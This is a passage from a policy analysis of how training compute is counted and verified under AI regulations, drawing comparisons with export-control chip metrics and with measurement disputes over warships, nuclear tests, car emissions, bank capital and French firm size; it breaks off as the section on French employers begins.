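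The study also combines the two estimates into one, but its main text uses the geometric mean and its annex uses the harmonic mean. For estimates a and b, these are √(ab) and 2ab/(a + b). The harmonic mean is lower whenever the estimates differ. If the larger estimate is r times the smaller one, then

harmonic mean / geometric mean = 2√r / (1 + r).

| Two estimates in FLOP | Ratio r | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
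|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0×10^24 and 1.12×10^25 | 1.4 | 9.5×10^24 | 9.3×10^24 |
| 7.2×10^24 and 1.44×10^25 | 2 | 1.02×10^25 | 9.6×10^24 |
| 6.6×10^22 and 6.6×10^23 (Llama 3.2 1B) | 10 | 2.1×10^23 | 1.2×10^23 |

When the two estimates differ by the average factor of 1.4, the choice of mean changes the result by only 1.4%. When they differ by a factor of two, it changes the result by 6%, which is enough to move the model in the second row across the European threshold. For Llama 3.2 1B, the harmonic mean is 43% lower, but both means are above 10^23. The choice of mean will therefore rarely decide whether a model is above a threshold, and it can do so only when the two estimates are on opposite sides of it.

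Under the JRC study's proposal, providers could also leave out minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total. This would save them from tracking many small computations in detail, though they would still need a rough estimate to know that these items stayed under 20%. The omission could also move a model below a threshold. If a provider left out 18% of a model's 1.2×10^25 FLOP, the declared total would be 9.8×10^24, just under the 10^25 threshold. If the provider also underestimated the rest by as much as the 30% margin allows, a model with a full total of about 1.6×10^25 could appear to be at the threshold. The Commission's guidelines contain no such exemption for minor items.

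### Outside estimates and Anthropic's disclosure

Outsiders have much less information. Epoch AI estimates training compute for its database from parameter and token counts where developers publish them, or from the number of chips and the training time. If neither is available, it may infer compute from benchmark scores by comparing the model with others whose compute is better known. Epoch AI labels its entries "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90% intervals of roughly a factor of 3, 10 and 31 in either direction. A "confident" estimate of 2×10^25 therefore has a 90% interval from about 7×10^24 to 6×10^25. A "confident" estimate would have to exceed 3×10^25 for its whole interval to be above the European threshold.

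Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that these models include some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic credits better algorithms for the low totals, and they may also explain the overestimates. Someone who infers compute from a model's performance assumes that its developer needed about as much compute as others did, so they will overestimate it for a developer with better algorithms.

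The discussion under backslashN's post on the forum LessWrong includes an example. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, had guessed that the original training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 FLOP. He assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which give

6 × 650×10^9 × 78×10^12 ≈ 3.0×10^26 FLOP.

After Anthropic's disclosure, he changed these figures to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which give

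6 × 450×10^9 × 27×10^12 ≈ 7.3×10^25 FLOP.

Neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two, but the total fell by a factor of four. The parameter count affects the total twice, because a smaller model also needs fewer tokens at a given ratio of tokens to parameters. Nesov had also assumed that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers, which let the same chips perform more operations, and he now considers 16-bit numbers more likely. His new figures are still guesses that he picked to fit the disclosure.

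Most of the Claude models released in 2026 apparently fall outside the American definition of a frontier model. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of its largest models, Mythos and Fable, which Nesov thinks could have exceeded 10^26. But it would owe transparency reports only for models above the threshold. A developer that kept every model below 10^26 would have no duties as a frontier developer in any of the three states, regardless of its models' capabilities or its revenue.

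Kaplan's statement matters less for the European threshold, since a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can easily exceed 10^25. But it weakens the case for raising that threshold. The JRC study recommended 10^26 on the grounds that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The higher threshold was meant to focus regulators on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but it would now miss some of the models regulators would most want to examine.

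Keeping the threshold at 10^25 also has a drawback. Epoch AI projects how many models will exceed various thresholds and concludes that regulators will have to deal with a large number of models or raise the thresholds over time.

### What regulators can check

Under California's law, developers manage risks and disclose their evidence, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports this approach but finds that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The European Commission could obtain a provider's training logs and chip records through its power to request information.

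A regulator can use such records to spot an implausible total. Suppose a provider declares 9×10^24 FLOP and its records show 6 million hours on H100 chips. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 2.1×10^25 operations in that time, so the declared total implies a utilisation of 42%, which is normal. If the records show 12 million hours, the implied utilisation is only 21%. The provider may have understated its total, or it may have spent many of those hours generating text for reinforcement learning, which has a lower utilisation. The regulator would need logs for each stage of training to distinguish between these explanations.

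Cloud companies could confirm the hours independently. According to the JRC study, their data about customers' workloads could be used to estimate the size of a training run, but the Commission's legal authority to obtain these data is unclear, and some cloud companies will probably resist to protect their customers' confidentiality. This check also doesn't work for developers that train in their own data centres.

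It is harder to find an undeclared training run. The JRC study suggests that cloud companies could be required to identify customers with access to large amounts of compute, as banks must identify theirs under money-laundering rules. Regulators could also keep a database of large clusters and their owners. For the European threshold, it would have to include fairly small clusters, because 5,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation can perform 10^25 operations in about 59 days. A developer could also split its work among several cloud companies.

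backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since developers may be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small to be monitored. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. In his view, a model as capable as Fable 5.0 could still take about 10^26 FLOP, even with the latest algorithms.

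The JRC study also recommends investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Such performance can justify a request for records, but it can't prove that a declaration is false. Outsiders had expected higher totals than Anthropic disclosed, so an accurate declaration could have looked suspicious. Reinforcement learning also makes performance harder to compare with compute. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

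Employees are better placed to reveal an undeclared run, or a training stage missing from both of a provider's estimates. The JRC study therefore recommends protected channels for staff at AI developers and cloud companies to report violations. Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, but they have to give reasons and will rarely know how much compute the developer used. According to the study, regulators are likely to have only a limited ability to verify compute comprehensively without new legal frameworks or international agreements.

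### The list of models with systemic risk

Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no deadline, and it is uncertain whether the Commission had published a list by December 2026.

A public list of models with systemic risk would help companies that modify models, because the fallback values in the one-third rule depend on whether the original model has systemic risk. It would also help outsiders notice missing models, but the list alone wouldn't show whether a model was below the threshold, its provider had rebutted the presumption, or its provider had failed to notify. Epoch AI's database could provide a partial comparison. But as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, the database will miss more of the models just above it, because they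 are less likely to be notable enough for Epoch AI to include or to have public documentation.

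## How export controls have measured computing power

Export officials wrote formulas for computing power three decades before AI laws required one. The United States and its allies require licences to sell powerful computers to some countries, partly because the machines can help design nuclear weapons and missiles. Exporters therefore have to calculate the computing power of each computer or chip and compare it with a limit. Most of these formulas measure speed, in operations per second, while the AI thresholds measure the total number of operations. But officials had to answer some of the same questions, such as how much a low-precision operation should count and which processors belong to one machine.

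### Composite Theoretical Performance

American exporters used the first formula, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), from August 1991 to April 2006. EU exporters also had to use CTP, and the 2004 version of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1334/2000* (2000) gives the whole method. The regulation's control list implemented the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries to coordinate their controls.

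An exporter first worked out R, the rate at which each arithmetic unit in the computer could complete operations, in millions per second. The next step adjusted R for the word length WL, the number of bits in each number:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96).

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. The exporter then combined the units, starting with the fastest:

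CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + … + CₙTPₙ.

Each C discounts a unit according to how closely the units are connected. Suppose a processor completes one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication per cycle and runs at a billion cycles per second. The method treats it as two units, each with a TP of 1,000. The first counts in full and the second has a C of 0.75 because the two share memory, so the processor's CTP is 1,750 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). A computer with 127 such processors sharing one memory would just exceed the EU's 2004 limit of 190,000 Mtops. For units with separate memories, C falls as the number of units grows, to 0.30 for each unit after the 256th. A thousand identical units with fast connections would count as about 353 units.

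The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, explained in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) why this formula needed replacing. Over the life of CTP, chips' clock speeds rose nearly a hundredfold and their designs became far more complex. Exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design details to calculate CTP, and even then experts had trouble agreeing on the result. The formula also ranked computers wrongly, because it overstated the performance of machines built from ordinary processors relative to specialised supercomputers. Officials could raise the limit as computers got faster, but that would not have corrected the ranking.

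Some countries still require CTP values, and Intel publishes them for customers there. It lists one of its Itanium chips at 160,930 Mtops, which is 85% of the EU's 2004 limit for a whole computer.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The United States and Japan proposed a simpler formula in 2005, and the Wassenaar countries accepted it unanimously. The US version appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, and took effect in April 2006. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is

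APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ,

where R is a processor's peak rate of floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. BIS based the 0.9 on the share of peak speed that vector machines achieved on the applications it cared about. The weights work like fixed utilisation figures, so exporters don't have to measure how efficiently their machines run.

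The guide works through several machines using only public information.

| Machine with 1,024 processors | Peak rate per processor | Weight | APP in weighted teraflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers connected by Ethernet, four processors in each | 5.2 billion | 0.3 | 0.00624 |
| Cray XT3 | 5.2 billion | 0.3 | 1.60 |
| Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer | 18 billion | 0.9 | 16.6 |

The first two machines have the same number of processors with the same peak speed, yet their ratings differ by a factor of 256. BIS added up processors across a proprietary network like Cray's, but not across standard networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, so the cluster had the APP of a single server, however many servers it contained. This rule may have made sense for the weapons calculations of 2006, but companies now train large AI models on thousands of servers connected by standard networks.

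The guide also covers cases the formula leaves open. Some processors can start three floating-point instructions per cycle, but an instruction that only loads or stores a number doesn't count as an arithmetic operation. The AI Act's definition mentions "assignment", which leaves it unclear whether such instructions count. Spare processors kept in case another fails don't count either. If a manufacturer can speed up a computer for an extra fee, the exporter rates it as shipped and recalculates after an upgrade. BIS still had to publish corrections to the new rule in March 2007, less than a year after it took effect.

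APP remains in use for whole computers. By October 2023, the US was raising the limit from 29 weighted teraflops to 70. But APP ignores all arithmetic on numbers with fewer than 64 bits, so a chip designed only for the 8-bit and 16-bit formats that AI developers use most has an APP of zero.

### The 2022 chip rule and Nvidia's A800 and H800

In October 2022, BIS introduced a separate control on chips for AI and supercomputing. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it had a score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Exporters calculated the score by multiplying the number of bits per operation by trillions of operations per second (TOPS). The transfer rate mattered because a large training run spreads its work over many chips that constantly share results.

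Nvidia's A100, a common training chip, met both conditions. It could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 8 × 624 = 4,992, and exchange 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but escaped the control by exchanging only 400 gigabytes per second. It later did the same with the faster H100, cutting its main links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to make the H800. Large training runs were still possible with the slower links, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800 chips.

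The rule also didn't define what counted as an "operation" when calculating the score. An exporter who counted a multiplication and the following addition as one operation would have scored the A100 at 2,496, far below the limit. Companies complained about this in their comments, and BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous.

According to KPMG, the 2022 rule also defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres long, 20 metres wide and 3 metres high. BIS used physical volume to decide how much equipment belonged to one machine, whereas APP calculations had relied on the type of network.

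### Total Processing Performance and performance density

BIS rewrote the chip control a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It had learned that some chips outside the 2022 control were nearly as useful for training AI models as those inside it. The new rule dropped the condition on data exchange and defined Total Processing Performance (TPP) as

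TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (a multiplication followed by an addition), in trillions per second. The 2 means that each step counts as two operations.

The H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers it can perform 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of 15,832. Under the rule's technical notes, exporters must use the highest value across all formats and ignore the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for matrices with many zeros. If the numbers being multiplied have different bit lengths, they use the longer length.

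Customers could also have got around a limit on TPP alone by buying a larger number of smaller chips. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. The stricter tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send data-centre chips in the second tier to China if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days.

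| Chip | TPP | Area in mm² | Density | Position under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Stricter tier |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Stricter tier |
| A800 slowed by 6% (hypothetical) | 4,692 | 826 | 5.7 | Second tier |
| A third of an A800 (hypothetical) | 1,664 | 275 | 6.0 | Stricter tier |
| A quarter of an A800 (hypothetical) | 1,248 | 207 | 6.0 | Outside both |
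| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside both |

The density test covers an A800 cut into thirds but not one cut into quarters, so the workaround still works with small enough chips. A designer can also lower the density by making a chip slower without making it smaller. Nvidia's H20, a later chip for the Chinese market, has about the same area as the H100 but a TPP just below 2,400. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which helps when a model generates text. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 anyway.

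The rule also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that manufacturers neither designed nor marketed for data centres. This exemption was meant mainly for gaming chips, and whether a chip qualified depended partly on how its maker advertised it.

Even this more careful text had a contradiction. In its reply to one comment, BIS wrote that it was keeping the condition on data exchange, but the control it adopted has no such condition. Baker McKenzie confirms that BIS removed it.

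### Four ways to weigh precision

TPP gives a 16-bit operation twice the weight of an 8-bit one, while the Commission counts every operation equally. The older export formulas weighted operations in two other ways. The table gives the weight of one floating-point operation relative to a 64-bit one.

| Number of bits | CTP | APP | TPP | The Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
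| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |

The bit length of the numbers used in training can determine whether a model exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a developer runs 5,000 H100 chips for 40 days at 40% of their peak speed. With 16-bit numbers, the chips perform 6.8×10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With 8-bit numbers, their peak speed is about twice as high, so they perform 1.37×10^25 operations, which is above it. If the law multiplied each operation by its bit length, as total processing performance (TPP) does in export controls, both runs would total about 1.1×10^26.

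TPP weights operations by bit length. This suits chips, because a chip can switch between formats and its rating shouldn't depend on which one the buyer uses. It suits models less well, because a law that weighted operations this way would rate the two runs in the example equally, even though the 8-bit run would probably produce the more capable model. That run can process twice as many tokens, and lower precision seems to reduce a model's ability only slightly.

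### The position in late 2026

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published further measures for advanced chips in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It issued a correction to them in February.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly concerns who uses the chips and where. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. The rule refers to the stricter chip category from 2023, so TPP and density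 appear to still determine which chips it covers.

The control on remote access raises a problem closer to that of measuring a training run. A datasheet gives a chip's speed but not how much computing a customer received, so a data centre would need usage records to show the amount. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau presents the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries.

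### The AI Diffusion rule's control on model weights

The US has also tried to control exports of models by their training compute. In January 2025, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same figure as in Executive Order 14110. The requirement would not have applied to weights that a developer had already published for anyone to download.

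That exemption made a model's status depend on whether its weights were published as well as on its training compute. Two models trained with 2×10^26 operations would have faced different rules if only one had published weights. A licence requirement would have achieved little for published weights, which are already available abroad, but the exempt models might have been just as capable as the controlled ones.

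BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before exporters had to start complying. Nobody had to justify a count of training operations under it, so it provides no evidence of how well such a count would work in export controls.

### What AI regulators can borrow

The 2006 guide requires a computer rating to be easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single number. Training compute is fairly easy to calculate for a dense model, because 6PD needs only two inputs. It isn't independent of software, because the number of operations depends on choices in the training software, such as which weights to freeze or how many practice attempts to discard. Auditing it is possible but harder than auditing a chip, because an inspector can test a chip at any time but can't watch a training run that has already finished.

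AI regulators could more easily copy how BIS supports its formulas. The APP guide names real machines and shows each step of the calculation, so a reader can check the examples against public documents. The Commission's eight examples are anonymous, and none shows how to count reinforcement learning. BIS also relied on a technical committee of officials and industry experts, which developed APP and helped write the notes for TPP. Regulated companies know enough to write a workable formula, though they also have an interest in a lenient one.

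Frequent revision is worth copying too. BIS received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, and replaced the metric about a year after introducing it, though Nvidia had time to sell chips designed around the first version. The EU's 10^25 threshold hasn't changed since the AI Act became law. Regulators may also need to change the metric itself when raising or lowering the limit would not help. CTP ranked ordinary machines too high compared with supercomputers, and training compute now ranks DeepSeek-V3 far below Llama 3.1 405B, although DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on several tests.

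Export control formulas all start from peak speed, so they don't require an estimate of utilisation. Applying this approach to training would mean multiplying the chips' peak speed by the time they ran. At the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, the result would be 1.7 to 5 times the number of operations the chips performed. The rule would be easier to check, but it would penalise developers whose chips spend a lot of time waiting.

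A chip's rating also depends only on its design. Every H100 of the same type has the same TPP, and anyone can calculate it from the manufacturer's documents. A file of weights, by contrast, doesn't include the number of operations used to produce it, and the total counted under the law can depend on events outside the training run. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, the same weights can be above or below the European threshold depending on whether the developer keeps its synthetic training text private.

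## How warships, nuclear tests, cars, banks and headcounts were measured

Regulators of warships, nuclear tests, cars, banks and French employers have also had to check numbers that the companies and governments they regulated knew much better. Some of the regulators' remedies worked much better than others.

### Warships: weight without fuel

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy by displacement, which is the weight of water a ship pushes aside and equals the ship's own weight. A cruiser could displace at most 10,000 tons.

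A ship gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the negotiators had to decide what to include in its weight. They defined "standard displacement" as the weight of the finished ship with its crew, engines, ammunition, food and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve feed water for its boilers. They also had to define the ton, since 10,000 treaty tons equal 10,160 metric tons.

They left out fuel because the navies needed very different amounts of it. American ships had to cross the Pacific, while Italian ships mostly stayed in the Mediterranean. Suppose an American cruiser carried 3,000 tons of fuel and an Italian one 1,000. If fuel had counted toward the 10,000 tons, the American designer would have had 7,000 tons left for everything else and the Italian 9,000. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history website, describes standard displacement as a useful compromise that still left the American ship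 somewhat weaker, probably because a ship with more fuel needs a larger hull, which counted toward the limit.

The exclusion let designers extend a ship's range while using little of its tonnage allowance. A thousand tons of extra armor used up a tenth of a cruiser's allowance, but with a thousand tons of extra fuel, only the weight of the additional hull and tanks counted. The naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 kept the definition for surface ships. For submarines, the 1930 treaty also excluded lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water.

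Even with a shared definition of tonnage, navies built ships that were too heavy. Naval Gazing reports extensive cheating on tonnage and considers Japan's Mogami-class cruisers probably the worst case.

A ship's standard condition included a full crew and full magazines but no fuel, so no ship ever sailed in it. An inspector could work out a ship's actual weight from how deep it sat in the water, but then had to subtract the fuel and feed water on board. Training compute has the same problem. The European Commission excludes recomputation but the chips' own counters include it, so someone, usually the developer, has to subtract it.

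Excluding something from an AI threshold can also weaken it more than excluding fuel weakened the treaty. Fuel gave a cruiser range but no extra guns or armor, so the treaty still limited the ship's fighting power. Publicly accessible synthetic data, which the Commission excludes, can directly improve the abilities the threshold is supposed to track.

### Nuclear tests: the same explosion in different rock

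In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The limit was to apply from the end of March 1976. Neither country ratified the treaty at first, but both said they would respect the limit.

The United States monitored Soviet tests mainly with seismometers outside the Soviet Union. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* divides this work into detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield. Explosions of this size were easy to detect and identify, but the yield estimates caused years of argument.

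Seismologists estimated the yield Y from the magnitude m, which measures the strength of the seismic waves on a logarithmic scale:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y.

The value of *a* depends on the rock under the test site. American scientists knew the yields of their Nevada tests, so they could calculate *a* for that site. But the rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the main Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan does. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produced a higher magnitude than an equal one in Nevada, so the Nevada formula overestimated its yield. If *b* is 0.75, an uncorrected difference of 0.23 in magnitude makes a 150-kiloton test look like a 300-kiloton one.

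In 1977, the Carter administration began to correct for this difference. Critics thought the administration was adjusting the measurement to avoid a confrontation. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the correction brought tests that had appeared to be around 300 kilotons within the limit, but within a year new Soviet tests again appeared to be about twice the limit. The Reagan administration later called several Soviet tests a likely violation.

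Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that these accusations came from ignoring the geology. The evidence favored their view. A separate analysis of Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 found that the seven largest had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons, as expected if the country was testing up to the limit but not beyond it. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, reported that extensive statistical studies had found the Soviet yields consistent with compliance.

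The two governments settled the matter in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each let the other's scientists set up instruments at one of its test sites so that both could measure the same explosions. They used a hydrodynamic method, which measures how fast the shock wave spreads through the rock close to the explosion. The resulting yield didn't depend on the rock between Kazakhstan and a distant seismometer, and they could compare it with the seismic estimate for the same test.

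The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with making ratification possible in December 1990. The treaty's verification protocol provides for both methods and requires seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. That is a third of the 150-kiloton legal limit, so verification doesn't depend on a country admitting that a test will be close to the limit.

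People who estimate training compute from outside a developer also rely on assumed conversions. An assumed utilisation of 40%, or a typical relationship between compute and test scores, can be as wrong for a particular developer as the Nevada formula was for Kazakhstan. Anthropic has said that public estimates of its models' compute had typically been too high, which suggests an error in the same direction as the Nevada formula's.

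A calibration would go out of date much faster for AI than for nuclear tests. The rock under Kazakhstan stays the same, so one well-measured explosion helps with every later test at that site. Utilisation changes with each new chip, model design and training method, so regulators would have to recalibrate regularly, perhaps for each generation of hardware.

The dispute also shows how people can exploit an uncertain measurement. Van der Vink and Paine write that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then presented them as a fatal flaw in seismic verification. Opponents of compute thresholds could do the same with a 30% margin of error for training compute. The 1977 correction looked suspicious even though it was broadly justified, so if the Commission ever corrects its counting method, it would do well to explain the correction before it knows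 which models benefit.

### Cars: the gap between the test and the road

EU carmakers must keep the average CO₂ emissions of their new cars below a target. Officials calculate the average from a laboratory test, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Carmakers therefore gain from anything that lowers emissions in the test, whether or not it lowers them on the road.

*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report from the International Council on Clean Transportation, tracks the difference over more than two decades. In 2017, the EU began replacing its old test with a more realistic one. The last row of the table comes from The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, which covers an analysis of 220,000 cars.

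| Type of car | Year of registration | Laboratory test | Source of road figures | Road emissions above the official value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion engine, including ordinary hybrids | 2001 | Old | Mainly drivers' reports | 4% |
| Same | 2016 | Old | Mainly drivers' reports | 37% |
| Same | 2018 | New | Drivers' reports | 8% |
| Same | 2021 | New | On-board monitors | 18% |
| Same | 2023 | New | On-board monitors | 19% |
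| Plug-in hybrid | 2021 | New | On-board monitors | 265% |
| Plug-in hybrid | 2023 | New | On-board monitors | 401% |
| Plug-in hybrid | 2024 | New | On-board monitors | About 500% |

The jump from 8% to 18% partly reflects the change of data source, since drivers' reports to a German website give a gap of only 11% to 12% for cars from 2021 to 2023. Estimates based on data from the monitors also differ. The Commission found a gap of 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesel cars registered in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*, while Díaz and colleagues found 18% for both together. The two teams presumably processed the data differently.

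The gap reduces what the targets achieve. Official average emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official figure fell by 16% and the estimated road figure by 1%.

The change of test gave carmakers an opportunity to make their 2025 target easier by recording high emissions in 2021, because the EU set the target as a percentage below each carmaker's 2021 level. Suppose a carmaker's cars really emit 100 grams per kilometre in the new test. A 15% cut would bring them to 85. If the carmaker gets them recorded at 110, the target becomes 93.5, and it has to cut only 6.5 grams instead of 15. Transport & Environment's *Ending the cheating and collusion* warned that raising the results by 10 grams would eliminate more than half of the fuel savings from the rules up to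 2025, which fits this calculation.

The more important fix was a second source of data. New cars have had to carry a device that records fuel use and distance since 2021, and new vans since 2022. National authorities must also by law retest vehicles already in use, according to the European Commission. The European Environment Agency explains that EU law requires the Commission to monitor the on-board data so that official values stay representative. By the end of 2026, the Commission must also assess whether it could adjust each carmaker's results from 2030 to stop the gap from growing.

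Plug-in hybrids show how much a single assumed number can matter. They have both a battery that drivers can charge from a socket and a combustion engine. The official value is

E = F × E_battery + (1 − F) × E_engine,

where F, the utility factor, is the assumed share of distance driven on electricity. LeRaffl (2026), in *Good on Paper*, gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre on petrol. With F at 75%, its official value is 40 grams. With F at 25%, it is 120. Drivers charge their cars much less often than the rules assume, so the real F is lower than the official one.

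A lot of money depends on F. A carmaker that exceeds its target pays €95 per excess gram for each new car it registered that year. One that registers a million cars and exceeds its target by 5 grams owes €475 million.

The EU had planned to lower the official utility factors on 29 November 2026. One day earlier, the Commission proposed keeping the old ones until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). The Commission described this as temporary flexibility that would let manufacturers invest in better vehicles. The German carmakers' association welcomed the proposal. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and LeRaffl gives 8 December as the date of a committee vote.

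In AI regulation, the closest equivalent of the utility factor is utilisation, which the Commission assumes to be 50% in its examples. If providers could choose between a default and their own measurement, those with high utilisation would prefer the default. As with cars, the sensible fix is to replace the assumption with measured data. But the delay in November shows that regulators can have data from millions of vehicles and still put off using them once companies have planned around the old figure.

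The comparison with cars works less well when we consider what each measurement is for. The car rules are meant to reduce exhaust CO₂, and the on-board monitors record something very close to that. Even a perfect count of training operations would only be a proxy for what a model can do. Testing the finished model's capabilities is closer to measuring a car's emissions on the road.

### Banks: thirty-two opinions about the same borrowers

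Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that they can absorb losses. Safer loans need less capital. Regulators therefore compare capital with risk-weighted assets:

capital ratio = capital / (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ),

where A is the amount of each loan or other asset and w is its risk weight. Many large banks calculate the weights with their own models, from the probability that a borrower defaults and the share of the loan the bank would then lose. A lower weight makes the same bank look better capitalised.

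Comparing two banks' average weights doesn't show whether either is too optimistic, because one may have safer customers. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, avoided this problem by having 32 banks assess the same borrowers. Its *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports that the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were.

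For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, these differences could move the reported ratio by up to 2 percentage points in either direction, though most banks fell within a narrower range. If the bank has €10 billion of capital, a ratio of 12% implies risk-weighted assets of €83 billion, and a ratio of 8% implies €125 billion, or 50% more. The Committee also had data from more than 100 banks, which suggested that most of the variation in risk weights came from real differences in what the banks owned.

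The banks' risk estimates agreed most for companies and least for governments. Governments rarely default, so the banks had little data from which to estimate losses. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* describes an earlier exercise in which 15 banks calculated the market risk of a hypothetical trading portfolio.

Supervisors used the results to press individual outliers to change their practices. International rules agreed in 2017 then added an output floor. A bank can still use its own models, but its total can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give:

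risk-weighted assets = max(own estimate, 0.725 × standard estimate).

If a bank's models give €60 billion and the standard weights give €100 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With capital of €6 billion, its ratio falls from 10% to 8.3%. The floor limits optimistic models, but it also raises the capital requirement for a bank whose loans really are unusually safe. Once the floor applies, making the loans safer doesn't reduce the requirement unless the standard weights fall too.

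The two methods of estimating training compute also rank models similarly but give different totals, and a fixed threshold depends on the total. Still, developers should find it easier to agree than banks did. A bank has to estimate losses that may never happen, and even years later it can be hard to tell whether the estimate was reasonable, whereas a finished training run performed a definite number of operations. If two developers used the same complete logs and their totals differed by half, they would most likely have interpreted the rules differently, and the regulator could fix that by clarifying the rules.

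### French employers: 49 on paper

French companies that reach 50 employees must set up a profit-sharing scheme and hold elections for a works council, which represents the staff and has its own budget. For many years, labor law, social security law and commercial law each defined this threshold differently (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*).

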